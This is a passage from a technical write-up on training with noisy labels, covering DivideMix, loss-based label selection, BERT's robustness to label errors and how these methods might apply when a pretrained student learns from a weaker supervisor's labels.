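where w is the probability that the label is correct. Arazo and colleagues combined this with mixup, a technique that trains a network on weighted averages of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels redrawn at random, final accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 26.3% for ordinary training. When they gave every example the same weights (0.8 for the label and 0.2 for the prediction), it fell to 74.6%. The mixture model therefore contributed about 12 points.

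DivideMix can also lower accuracy when there is little label noise. On CIFAR-100 with all labels correct, it reached 70.3%, compared with 74.8% for mixup alone and 76.1% for ordinary training. The losses of correct labels don't form two groups, so the method sometimes replaces a correct label with a wrong prediction.

### One epoch of DivideMix

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) combines a mixture model with MixMatch. It uses two networks that sort the data for each other, to limit how much each one reinforces its own selection errors. Both networks first train on all the labels, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. Each later epoch has five steps, described here for training network A.

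**1. Fit the mixture.** Network B computes its loss on every example, and expectation-maximization fits two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the losses. Arazo and colleagues had used beta distributions, which can be lopsided and so can fit the way losses of correct labels pile up near zero. Li and colleagues found that beta curves came out too flat and failed when labels were flipped to similar classes. The better choice seems to depend on the data. In Arazo and colleagues' experiments, replacing beta curves with Gaussian ones lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 83.5%, and *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) also reports better results with beta curves.

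**2. Compute the probability that each label is correct.** By Bayes' rule, this is

w = π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) / [π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂)]

where N is the height of the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and curve 1 is the one with the lower mean. Suppose the fit assigns 75% of examples to a curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and 25% to a curve with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

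| Loss for network B | Probability w that the label is correct | Treatment at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | keep the label |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | keep the label |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | discard the label, keep the input |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | discard the label, keep the input |

The probability falls steeply between 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold corresponds to a loss of about 0.79.

**3. Refine the kept labels.** The new target is w times the given label plus 1 − w times network A's average prediction over two randomly altered versions of the image. For example, if a film review in a two-class task is labelled "positive", with w equal to 0.78 and A giving "positive" a probability of 0.4, the target for "positive" is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.4 = 0.87. Sharpening then squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the target to 0.98.

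**4. DivideMix guesses labels for the rejected examples.** It averages the two networks' predictions and sharpens the result. If the networks give "positive" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.3, and sharpening raises the target for "negative" from 0.7 to 0.84. The discarded label does not directly affect this guess.

**5. Mix and train.** The method blends each example with a random partner from either set, and blends their targets in the same proportions. The first example always has a weight of at least one half. Network A then minimizes

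L = L_kept + λᵤL_rejected + L_balance

L_kept is the cross-entropy on blends in which a kept example has the larger weight. L_rejected is the squared error on the other blends, scaled by λᵤ. Berthelot and colleagues prefer squared error for guessed labels because it is bounded, so a wrong guess has limited effect. L_balance discourages the network from predicting one class for every example, which could otherwise be an easy way to reduce the loss when most targets are guesses.

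Network B then trains in the same way on a division based on A's losses. Both networks sort the whole dataset again at the next epoch, so a rejected label can be used again if its loss falls.

### The confidence penalty

Warm-up on all the labels works under symmetric noise, but it can spoil the mixture fit when labels flip to a similar class, because the network fits many of the wrong labels within the first few epochs and becomes very confident. Li and colleagues show that after ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise of this kind, most losses are close to zero and the mixture model cannot separate clean examples from mislabeled ones.

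Their remedy is to subtract the entropy of the network's prediction from the loss during warm-up:

warm-up loss = −ln p(given label) − H, where H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Entropy is high when the prediction is spread over several classes, so this rewards less certain predictions. For a single two-class example, the combined loss is lowest when the given label has a probability of about 0.78. The cross-entropy there is about 0.25, so even a fully fitted label no longer has a loss of zero. As a result, the losses are more spread out and the Gaussian curves fit them better.

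The penalty works only if wrong labels are still harder for the network to fit. If the network has fitted a correct label and a wrong one equally well, both have the same loss with or without the penalty. Li and colleagues' ablations (runs with one part removed) do not include a run without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unclear.

### Results on images

The table gives accuracy at each method's best epoch. In the first six rows, the percentage is the share of labels redrawn at random from all classes.

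| Dataset and noise | All labels | Mixup alone | Arazo and colleagues | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9% | 71.6% | 86.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 42.7% | 52.2% | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.7% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9% | 30.8% | 48.2% | 60.2% |
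| CIFAR-10, 40% flips to similar classes | 85.0% | not reported | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Clothing1M | 69.2% | not reported | 71.0% | 74.8% |

DivideMix also stays close to its best accuracy through the end of training. Its average accuracy over the last ten epochs on CIFAR was at most 1.3 points below its best, whereas the accuracy of ordinary training at 80% noise fell from 62.9% to 26.1%.

At 20% noise, mixup alone comes within half a point of DivideMix at its best epoch, even though it doesn't identify wrong labels. Its accuracy then falls to 92.3% by the end of training. Sorting the labels makes a large difference only when many more of them are wrong. The gains are much smaller on Clothing1M, where the errors occurred naturally, with DivideMix 5.5 points ahead of ordinary training and 1.3 points ahead of the best earlier method.

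### How much comes from selection

Li and colleagues removed parts of DivideMix to see how much each contributes.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% redrawn | CIFAR-10, 40% similar classes | CIFAR-100, 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 93.2% | 93.4% | 60.2% |
| Two networks in training, one at test time | 93.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| One network that sorts its own data | 92.6% | 91.9% | 56.7% |
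| No label refinement | 93.0% | 87.7% | 58.7% |
| No augmentation | 92.2% | 89.5% | 58.2% |
| One network with the original MixMatch | 89.7% | 86.5% | 55.3% |
| All labels, ordinary training | 62.9% | 85.0% | 19.9% |

Training with a second network adds only 0.4 to 1.6 points (the difference between the second and third rows), not counting the benefit of averaging the two networks' predictions at test time.

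Under random noise, one network with the original MixMatch already achieves most of the gain. When labels are flipped to similar classes, the same version is only 1.5 points better than ordinary training, and label refinement accounts for much of the remaining improvement. Refinement changes only the labels that the method keeps, so its large effect suggests that many of those are wrong. DivideMix does well on this kind of noise partly because it corrects wrong labels that its selection step kept.

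Li and colleagues set λᵤ, the weight on the separate loss for rejected examples, to zero for flips to similar classes, for 20% random noise on CIFAR-10 and for Clothing1M. In those experiments, the rejected images still enter training, but mainly as the smaller share of a blend with a kept image. They used larger values of λᵤ, up to 150, when there was more random noise or more classes. They chose λᵤ for the CIFAR experiments with a small validation set, but a developer with only weak labels would have to choose it without reliable labels.

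None of these ablations trains on the selected examples alone. Wang and colleagues did this for ChronoSelect, their method based on the direction of the loss. On CIFAR-100 with 40% input-dependent noise, accuracy was 49.1% when training on all labels and 71.2% when training on only the clean group. Adding the rejected images without their labels raised it to 73.9%, and adding the boundary cases with their labels raised it to 78.3%. Selection therefore accounts for about 22 of the 29 points gained, and the rejected images for fewer than three. The split could differ for DivideMix, because ChronoSelect selects by another rule and gives the rejected images a low weight. *ProMix* (2022), which presents a later method of the same type, also concludes from its ablations that semi-supervised training depends on a sufficiently clean initial selection.

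### Later tests

Researchers still use DivideMix as a standard comparison, although newer methods have overtaken it. *XMix* (2026) reports its accuracy as 92.6% on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, whose labels come from crowd workers, and 71.1% on the hundred-class version. On a subset of the WebVision web photographs, DivideMix scores 77.3%, and the best newer method in the comparison scores 81.6%.

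DivideMix's results on artificial input-dependent noise vary widely with the noise rate. Wang and colleagues report 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 40% noise rate and 85.5% at 60%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls from 76.1% at 40% noise to 46.7% at 60%, where ChronoSelect still reaches 69.4%. DivideMix also trails ChronoSelect on CIFAR-100 when 40% of labels flip to similar classes, scoring 55.6% against 76.3%. On images of tissue samples, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that DivideMix scored 88.4% at 50% input-dependent noise, well above the 76.6% that ordinary training reached at its best epoch, but only 11.5% at 90% noise.

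DivideMix can work when label errors depend on the input, but it can fail abruptly as those errors become more common. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) suggests that this happens because DivideMix, like co-teaching, needs losses that form two distinct groups, and that both methods therefore fail in the same high-noise settings. *Manifold DivideMix* (2023) also attributes failures at high noise to the many wrong labels that loss-based selection keeps.

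### When the two groups of losses overlap

A two-component fit always returns two components, whether or not the data contain two groups. Suppose again that 750 of 1,000 labels are correct, that the losses of correct and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, and that the fit recovers both curves perfectly. The table shows what happens as the two curves move closer together if we keep every label with w of at least 0.5.

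| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | w for a wrong label of average loss | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 741 | 11 | 98.6% |
| 1.7 | 0.42 | 699 | 106 | 86.8% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 709 | 181 | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 745 | 244 | 75.4% |

As the overlap grows, w moves towards 0.75, the overall share of correct labels, for every example, so nearly every example passes the threshold. The estimated noise rate is still exactly right in every row, so a correct estimate doesn't show that the method has identified which labels are wrong.

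In practice the fit would be worse than this. When the means are less than two standard deviations apart, the combined distribution has only one peak, and the groups can only be separated by the shape of that peak. Real losses are not bell-shaped, so the second component may describe the long tail of a single group.

The mixture can also fail by separating the losses into two clear groups that don't correspond to correct and wrong labels. Suppose the student gives a low loss to 600 correct labels on easy inputs and to 200 wrong labels that it has learned to predict, and a high loss to the remaining 150 correct and 50 wrong labels. The mixture could fit these losses almost perfectly, with w close to 0 or 1 for every example. The estimated noise rate would be 20%, close to the true 25%, but only 75% of the 800 kept labels would be correct, the same share as before selection.

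Some researchers have adjusted the mixture to allow for such cases. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) fits three curves and uses the middle one for examples that are hard to learn. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) keeps a label only if w is above 0.95. It also compares the training loss with other signals and finds the loss more accurate on naturally occurring errors. A stricter threshold helps with the overlap in the table but would not remove the 200 predictable errors in the last example, because their w is close to 1.

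Arazo and colleagues encountered a related problem on Clothing1M. They started from a network pretrained on other images and found that it fit much of the label noise after one epoch of finetuning, which made the mixture model less useful. They suspected that the structure of the errors and the low learning rate caused this. In their CIFAR experiments, a high learning rate during warm-up had helped keep clean and mislabeled examples apart.

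### When guessed labels are better than discarded ones

Replacing rejected labels with the student's guesses helps only if, on those examples, the guesses are right more often than the labels were. In the earlier two-class example with a cut-off at ln 2, the student rejected 350 labels, of which 200 were wrong and 150 correct. It disagrees with all of them, so using its guesses reverses all 350. This corrects 200 labels and makes 150 wrong, so the number of correct labels in the dataset rises from 750 to 800.

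But all 1,000 labels are now the student's own predictions, so they are exactly as accurate as the student, here 80%. A student that was right on only 70% of the examples would have made the labels worse. Once this has happened, the weak labels no longer add information, and further training can only make the student more consistent with itself. (The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues use also trains a student partly on its own predictions.)

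DivideMix softens this effect by using probabilities and two networks, and by mixing some of the given label into the target for each kept example. The given labels also matter more with ten or a hundred classes, because rejecting a label does not determine what replaces it. The student's accuracy on the rejected examples still matters most, and it is hard to check without true labels. The student and the supervisor disagree on these examples, so high average accuracy may come mostly from the others.

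### Parts that do not carry over to text

Li and colleagues tested DivideMix only on images and left language to future work. The mixture fit, the refinement of kept labels and the guesses from two networks use only losses and predicted probabilities, so they apply to text unchanged, but mixing and augmentation would need to be adapted.

Mixup cannot average two sentences directly as it does two images, so *FreeAL* (2023) averages their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. It blends the labels in the same proportions and mixes only examples that it has classed as clean. The CIFAR results do not show how well mixup resists wrong labels when it is applied to embeddings.

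Augmentation relies on changes that keep the correct label the same. A mirrored or slightly cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but deleting one word from "not worth watching" can reverse a review. Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation must be suited to each kind of data. Removing augmentation from DivideMix lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 4.6 points on the CIFAR datasets, so a text version could probably omit it with a moderate drop in accuracy. Omitting mixup may matter more, since mixup alone accounted for most of the improvement at the lowest noise rate, but Li and colleagues did not test DivideMix without it.

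## What changes when the student is a pretrained model

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. Before training, their losses did not indicate which labels were correct, and any later signal came from the other labels in the dataset. Pretraining exposes a language model to film reviews, news and exam questions, so it may favour the right answer before it is trained on any weak labels. This affects three premises behind small-loss selection: the student fits correct labels first, its early loss therefore ranks labels by correctness, and a second student can catch the first one's mistakes.

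### Loss before any finetuning

If the student already has an answer to each question, its loss on a weak label initially measures how well the label matches that answer. With two classes and hard labels, a cut-off at ln 2 keeps exactly the labels that agree with the student. The share of kept labels that are correct then depends on whether the student and the supervisor make mistakes on the same examples. Suppose the supervisor labels 750 of 1,000 examples correctly and the student, before finetuning, would answer 800 correctly.

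| Where the student's 200 mistakes fall | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on examples the supervisor gets wrong | 750 | 200 | 78.9% | 100% |
| Independently of the supervisor's mistakes | 600 | 50 | 92.3% | 80% |
| All on examples the supervisor gets right | 550 | 0 | 100% | 73.3% |

In every row, the kept labels are the student's own predictions. Training on them cannot directly change any of those answers, though it can make the student more confident in them. Selection can still be useful in the middle row, because the student is right on 92.3% of the kept examples but only 80% of the whole dataset. The weak labels help identify which predictions are worth reinforcing, and training on those may improve the student's answers on other examples.

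Selection is harmful when the student has a false belief that the supervisor doesn't share. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 questions depend on a fact the student gets wrong, and the supervisor labels 45 of them correctly. Small-loss selection keeps the 15 wrong labels and discards the 45 correct ones, which were the only data that could have corrected the student. This would hardly show up in the overall purity and coverage. The same problem arises when the labels follow a standard that pretraining could not have taught, such as one company's rules for acceptable replies, because the student's prior answer is then only a guess about what the company wants.

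A pretrained model's initial loss may also not reflect what the model knows. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies three language models that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative by generating the label. One of them, the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, scored 1.1% before finetuning and 94.1% after finetuning on true labels. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was presumably not producing answers in the expected form before finetuning. Its initial loss would have reflected how well it matched the format more than how well it judged sentiment.

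Burns and colleagues replaced the language model's output layer with a two-class one, initialized with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Unless the input explains what 0 and 1 stand for, the initial loss of such a student has little to do with the question. A prompt can bring out more of the model's knowledge. On seven of their language tasks, prompting did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. Comparing the weak labels with the student's answers before finetuning could help in such cases.

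A developer could separate the student's prior knowledge from what it learns during finetuning by recording each example's loss under a suitable prompt before finetuning and again later. A loss that was low from the start reflects prior knowledge, while one that fell during finetuning reflects something the student learned from the weak labels, which could be either the task or the supervisor's mistakes.

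### BERT's plateau before memorization

The strongest evidence that pretraining helps with random errors comes from BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters that was widely used for text classification. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, finetuned it to recognize names of people, places and organizations in news text. They randomly permuted up to 50% of the training labels and found three phases:

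1. *Fitting.* Performance rises quickly on both the training data and held-out data as BERT learns patterns that many examples share.
2. *Settling.* Performance stays nearly constant for several epochs. BERT predicts the true class for most of the mislabelled words and ignores their given labels.
3. *Memorization.* BERT fits the wrong labels, and its performance on held-out data falls.

With 30% noise, the held-out score during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. This phase was shorter with more noise. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same type, went through the same phases.

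After four epochs of finetuning, the losses separated correct from wrong labels almost perfectly. Tänzer and colleagues split the losses into two groups at the threshold that minimized the variation within each group and treated the high-loss group as mislabelled, a method that needs no forget rate. The last two columns of the table show their results converted into purity and coverage, taking the noise level as the share of wrong labels.

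| Noise | Wrong labels found | Flagged labels that were wrong | Purity of the rest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Pretraining seems to cause the plateau, but it doesn't guarantee a long period in which to select examples. A randomly initialized BERT scored lower and began to fit the wrong labels without a plateau first. An image network pretrained on a large photograph collection also had no plateau when Tänzer and colleagues finetuned it on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. Arazo and colleagues had similar trouble with a pretrained network on shop photographs.

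Pretrained BERT also forgot fewer examples. It later misclassified only 3% of those it had once classified correctly, compared with 10% for the version without pretraining and 78% for an older type of language network. Because its predictions fluctuate so little, a single loss measurement should be more reliable than for a network trained from scratch, and averaging the loss over many epochs should be less necessary.

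Discarding correct labels is risky when a class is rare. BERT did not predict a class at all on held-out text until the training data contained about 25 examples of it, and it needed about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. If a class has 30 correct labels and selection discards six, leaving 24, the student might never learn to predict that class.

### Generalizing first without pretraining

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same order in small language models trained from scratch. One four-layer model learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples. In 5% of these, a random number with every digit wrong replaced the correct sum. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. A second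 model, which answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", behaved similarly.

Both models ended up answering new questions with near-perfect accuracy while also reproducing nearly all of the wrong training labels. This is further evidence against the harm claim, at least when only 5% of labels are wrong. Du and colleagues also decoded the addition model's intermediate layers. One layer before the end, they could read off the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorized one for about a tenth. At the final layer, they could read off the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized one for about 100%. The network was still computing many of the correct answers, but its loss no longer showed this because loss depends only on the output.

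These models had no prior knowledge, so the study shows that language models can fit correct labels first without pretraining, but not what pretraining adds. The wrong answers were also impossible to predict from the question. Du and colleagues point out that not all networks learn in this order, since some memorize their training data long before they generalize, a phenomenon called grokking.

### Noise-handling methods applied to BERT

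If BERT already resists random label errors, a selection method can help less. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* with co-teaching and three other methods. They randomly changed labels in AG-News, which has news articles in four classes, and IMDB, which has film reviews in two. They also used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá whose labels already contained errors because an automatic rule had assigned them from word lists. The rule might label a headline "Africa", for example, because it names an African country. They gave co-teaching the true noise rate.

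Early stopping in this table means choosing the best checkpoint on held-out examples that are themselves noisily labelled. Co-teaching used it too.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Clean labels | All labels, no early stopping | All labels, early stopping | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% uniform | 94.4% | 84.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 94.4% | 43.8% | 85.5% | 84.7% |
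| AG-News, 45% to one other class | 94.4% | 64.7% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 40% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| Yorùbá, 33% from word lists | 74.5% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 61.4% |
| Hausa, 50% from word lists | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 31.7% |

On AG-News, early stopping recovered most of the lost accuracy and co-teaching added nothing. On the IMDB film reviews, co-teaching was 3.5 points better at 40% noise and varied much less between runs, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods improves BERT's best performance is slightly too strong for that dataset. IMDB is also the only two-class dataset here, which makes it the closest to Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

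The losses explain much of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues recorded them when early stopping ended the training and measured how often a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. On AG-News with 70% of labels wrong, the rate was above 90% without any special method. It was clearly lower on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, and none of the methods raised it. BERT can learn to associate a country's name with the label "Africa" about as easily as it learns the real topics, so it fits correct and wrong labels at similar rates.

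The Hausa result has another explanation. Among headlines labelled "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumber correct ones, which breaks the condition under which Gui and colleagues proved that correct labels have lower losses. The Yorùbá labels satisfy the more usual form of this condition, that each class receives its correct label more often than any other. Their losses still separated correct labels from wrong ones poorly, which suggests that how predictable the errors are matters too. But the Yorùbá training set has only 1,340 headlines, and BERT reached 74.5% even with clean labels, so some of the overlap in losses may come from correct labels that were hard to learn.

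The very low score for co-teaching on Hausa may be due to the training settings. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) ran co-teaching on the same data and obtained 48.1% on Hausa, slightly above the 47.0% for ordinary training. On Yorùbá, co-teaching reached 64.4%, against 64.7% for ordinary training. Together, the two studies suggest that co-teaching doesn't help with word-list errors, but they don't establish that it does serious damage.

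### Label flips in larger models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* extends the evidence to newer and larger models. The researchers fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 10,000 Yelp reviews after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews.

| Model | Before finetuning | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
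| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.1% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 70.0% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 1.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Qwen2 was the only model that could do much of the task before finetuning, and it lost the most accuracy. Its prior knowledge evidently didn't protect it from the wrong labels.

The differences between models are not very reliable, though. With three other random seeds, which affect the starting values and the order of the data, Llama-2's accuracy in the 40% condition was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. That range is wider than any gap between the finetuned models in the table. The flips were probably not random, because the GPT-2 score at 40% matches the one that *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports for flipping the most influential examples, while randomly chosen flips gave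 82.3%.

The study reports accuracy at the end of training, not the loss on each example over time. It shows that heavy label noise can seriously damage a pretrained model, but not whether the model fitted the correct labels first or whether the flipped ones could have been identified from its early losses.

### Overfitting within one epoch

Burns and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on timing, because their wrong labels come from a weaker model. In their reward-modelling task, the student learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. It trains for one epoch, seeing each comparison once. When the student was only slightly more capable than its supervisor, its true accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended.

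This cannot be memorization in the sense of the earlier sections, since no example had been repeated. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples. More data would not solve this because, as Burns and colleagues note, a student that fitted unlimited weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

To measure the harm, they compared the student at the end of training with the same student at the step where its true accuracy was highest. Stopping at that step improved PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling, where ordinary finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On the language tasks, which ran for two epochs, the improvement was about 15 points. Picking the best of several noisy measurements slightly overstates these gains. A developer can't use this method, because finding the best step requires true labels.

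Stopping at the step with the best accuracy on held-out weak labels captured only part of the improvement available from early stopping. On the language tasks, PGR at the best possible step was still about 10 points higher, and about 15 points higher when the capability gap was large. With the auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions, the difference for large gaps fell to about 5 points.

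In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, noisy held-out labels were much better for choosing when to stop training if their errors were random than if the errors came from word lists. With random errors at moderate noise levels, using noisy labels instead of clean ones often lowered BERT's accuracy by less than half a point. With word-list errors, the average drop was between one and two points. The type of error matters because it affects whether agreement with the held-out labels tracks true accuracy. If a random 25% of labels in a two-class task are flipped, a student with true accuracy a agrees with a share 0.25 + 0.5a of the held-out labels, so agreement rises and falls with accuracy. If the errors are predictable, the held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels, and agreement can keep rising while true accuracy falls.

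### When to read the loss if each example is seen once

Co-teaching usually reaches its full forget rate at epoch 10, and Tänzer and colleagues examined BERT's losses after epoch 4, so a student that trains for only one or two epochs needs a schedule measured in steps. A dataset of 10,000 examples in batches of 32 has about 313 steps per epoch, and small-loss selection may be useful for only a fraction of them.

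If the student sees each example only once, the training program can compute the loss on an example just before updating on it, when the student cannot have memorized its label. But losses computed at different points in the epoch come from different versions of the student. If the average loss on correct labels falls from 0.69 at the start of the epoch to 0.30 at the end, a wrong label with a loss of 0.60 near the end would rank as more trustworthy than a typical correct label at the start.

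Co-teaching removes most of this problem by ranking examples only within their own batch. But the quality of the selection will still vary over training, because the student may not yet have learned the task in early batches and may have learned the supervisor's mistakes by later ones.

An alternative that takes more compute is to score every example with the same model. Stopping partway through an epoch to compute all the losses would favour the examples the student had already trained on. Agro and Aldarmaki avoid this by dividing the training data into several parts. For each part, they finetune BERT on the other parts and compute its loss on the one left out. They then discard examples with a loss above a threshold and train a final model on the rest. This raised accuracy on Hausa only from 47.0% to 47.2% and lowered it on Yorùbá from 64.7% to 62.2%.

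Their test provides little evidence about stricter filters because they only tried thresholds between 6 and 8. If they used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the filter would discard a label only if the model gave it a probability below 0.25%, so most wrong labels would probably pass. A stricter threshold could still miss the word-list errors. Holding out an example prevents the model from memorizing its label, but the model can still learn these errors from the other parts of the data, which contain the same kind of error.

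The student's loss on the weak labels is free of anything learned from the supervisor only if it is measured before finetuning. At that point the student's own mistakes can still distort the loss, but it hasn't yet learned the supervisor's. A loss measured later reflects both kinds of mistakes, in proportions that depend on how quickly the student learns each.

### Soft labels and the supervisor's confidence

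Burns and colleagues used soft labels for both the language tasks and reward modelling, which complicates any ranking by loss. Let q be the supervisor's probabilities for an example and p the student's. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ q(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes c. Adding and subtracting Σ q(c) ln q(c) splits it into two parts:

loss = −Σ q(c) ln q(c) + Σ q(c) ln [q(c)/p(c)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

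H(q), the entropy of the weak label, is high when the supervisor's prediction is uncertain and doesn't depend on the student. Only KL(q‖p), the kind of divergence JoCoR uses, reflects disagreement between the two models.

| Supervisor's probability for its favoured class | Student's probability for that class | Entropy of the label | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
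| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The confident label in the first row has the lowest loss, although the student matches it least closely. In the last row, the student strongly favours the supervisor's class, yet its loss is the highest of the three. If the supervisor is confident but wrong in the first row and unsure but right in the last, small-loss selection will prefer the wrong label.

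How much the supervisor's confidence matters changes during training. With two classes, the loss can be written as

loss = −ln(1 − p) − q ln[p/(1 − p)]

where p and q are now the two models' probabilities for the same class. A student that has no opinion, with p = 0.5, has a loss of ln 2 on every soft label, so the ranking contains no information at all. Once the student leans towards a class, its loss is lower the more confidently the supervisor favours the same class. A student that has learned to reproduce every soft label exactly has a divergence of zero throughout. Its losses equal the entropies, and selecting by loss is then the same as selecting by the supervisor's confidence.

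Selecting confident labels may be reasonable, since a supervisor is often more accurate when it is more confident, but a developer can do that without a student, and it removes the questions on which the supervisor was unsure, where a stronger model might help most. Subtracting the entropy and ranking by divergence alone can give a label with no information the best possible rank, because the divergence is zero when both models give each class a probability of 0.5. A simpler solution is to convert each soft label to the supervisor's most probable class for ranking and keep the original probabilities for training. The ranking then depends only on the probability the student gives that class.

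### Two students from one checkpoint

Co-teaching relies on different random starting weights to make two networks differ. Two students finetuned from the same pretrained checkpoint start with the same knowledge and the same false beliefs. A wrong label that matches one of these false beliefs has a low loss for both students, so neither can filter it out for the other. In the earlier calculation, the correlation between their mistakes is close to 1 at the start, so exchanging examples changes little.

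In one plausible setup, the two students in co-teaching would never differ. Burns and colleagues initialize even the new output layer with fixed weights from the checkpoint, and co-teaching gives both networks the same batches. If finetuning involves no other randomness, the students compute identical losses, select the same examples and receive the same updates. The second student then doubles the compute without changing the result.

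Random seeds can create differences between models finetuned from the same checkpoint if the seeds control the order of the data or the starting values of newly added weights. The size of these differences seems to depend on the labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, models finetuned on clean labels with different seeds had internal representations with a similarity of at least 0.89, where 1 means the same structure. With 40% of labels flipped, the same checkpoint produced accuracies from 27.2% to 95.7%.

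A large difference between the two students isn't necessarily useful. Suppose a partner answers only 27% of two-class questions correctly, never answers outside the two labels, and makes its mistakes independently of the label errors. Given 600 correct and 400 wrong labels, it would agree with 162 of the correct ones and 292 of the wrong ones. Only 36% of the examples it selects would have correct labels, compared with 60% under random selection. Exchanging examples works best when the students are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

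Agro and Aldarmaki give some indirect evidence on how to produce such students. They finetuned several classifiers from one multilingual BERT model and averaged their predictions, which helps more when the classifiers make different mistakes.

| How the classifiers differ | Hausa | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| Different starting values and training settings | 46.4% | 67.3% |
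| Different random subsets of the training data | 47.1% | 67.6% |
| Different training methods | 48.3% | 67.8% |

On Yorùbá, all three ways of creating variety improved accuracy by about three points. On Hausa, where half the labels are wrong, the gains were small or absent. The classifiers probably learned the same word-list errors however they were trained. Averaging can also improve accuracy when the labels are clean, so some of the gain on Yorùbá may not come from catching label errors.

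All of these changes leave the pretrained knowledge in place. Giving the two students different prompts might vary which parts of it they use, but a false belief would probably survive most rewordings. Starting from two models with different pretraining data is more direct, but both will have learned from much of the same public text and may share common misconceptions. A developer without true labels can partly check whether the two students differ in a useful way by comparing the examples they select. If the selections are nearly the same, exchanging them can't have much effect, but a difference alone doesn't show that either student is catching the other's mistakes, because they may be discarding different correct labels.

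## Weak-label errors that the student can predict

A small model that labels film reviews will tend to give similar reviews similar labels, including when it is wrong. Its mistakes can be predicted from the input, so a strong student might learn them just as it learns the task. The loss on a wrong label could then fall as early as the loss on a correct one, which is the main objection to selecting weak labels by loss. This problem differs from memorization because a student that has learned the small model's mistakes will repeat them on new examples.

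### Predictability depends on the student

A wrong weak label is a predictable error for a given student if the student would give the example the same wrong label after training only on the other weakly labelled examples. The probability of this, over repeated training runs, measures how predictable the error is. Feldman's memorization score subtracts this probability from the probability that the student gives the label when the example is in its training set.

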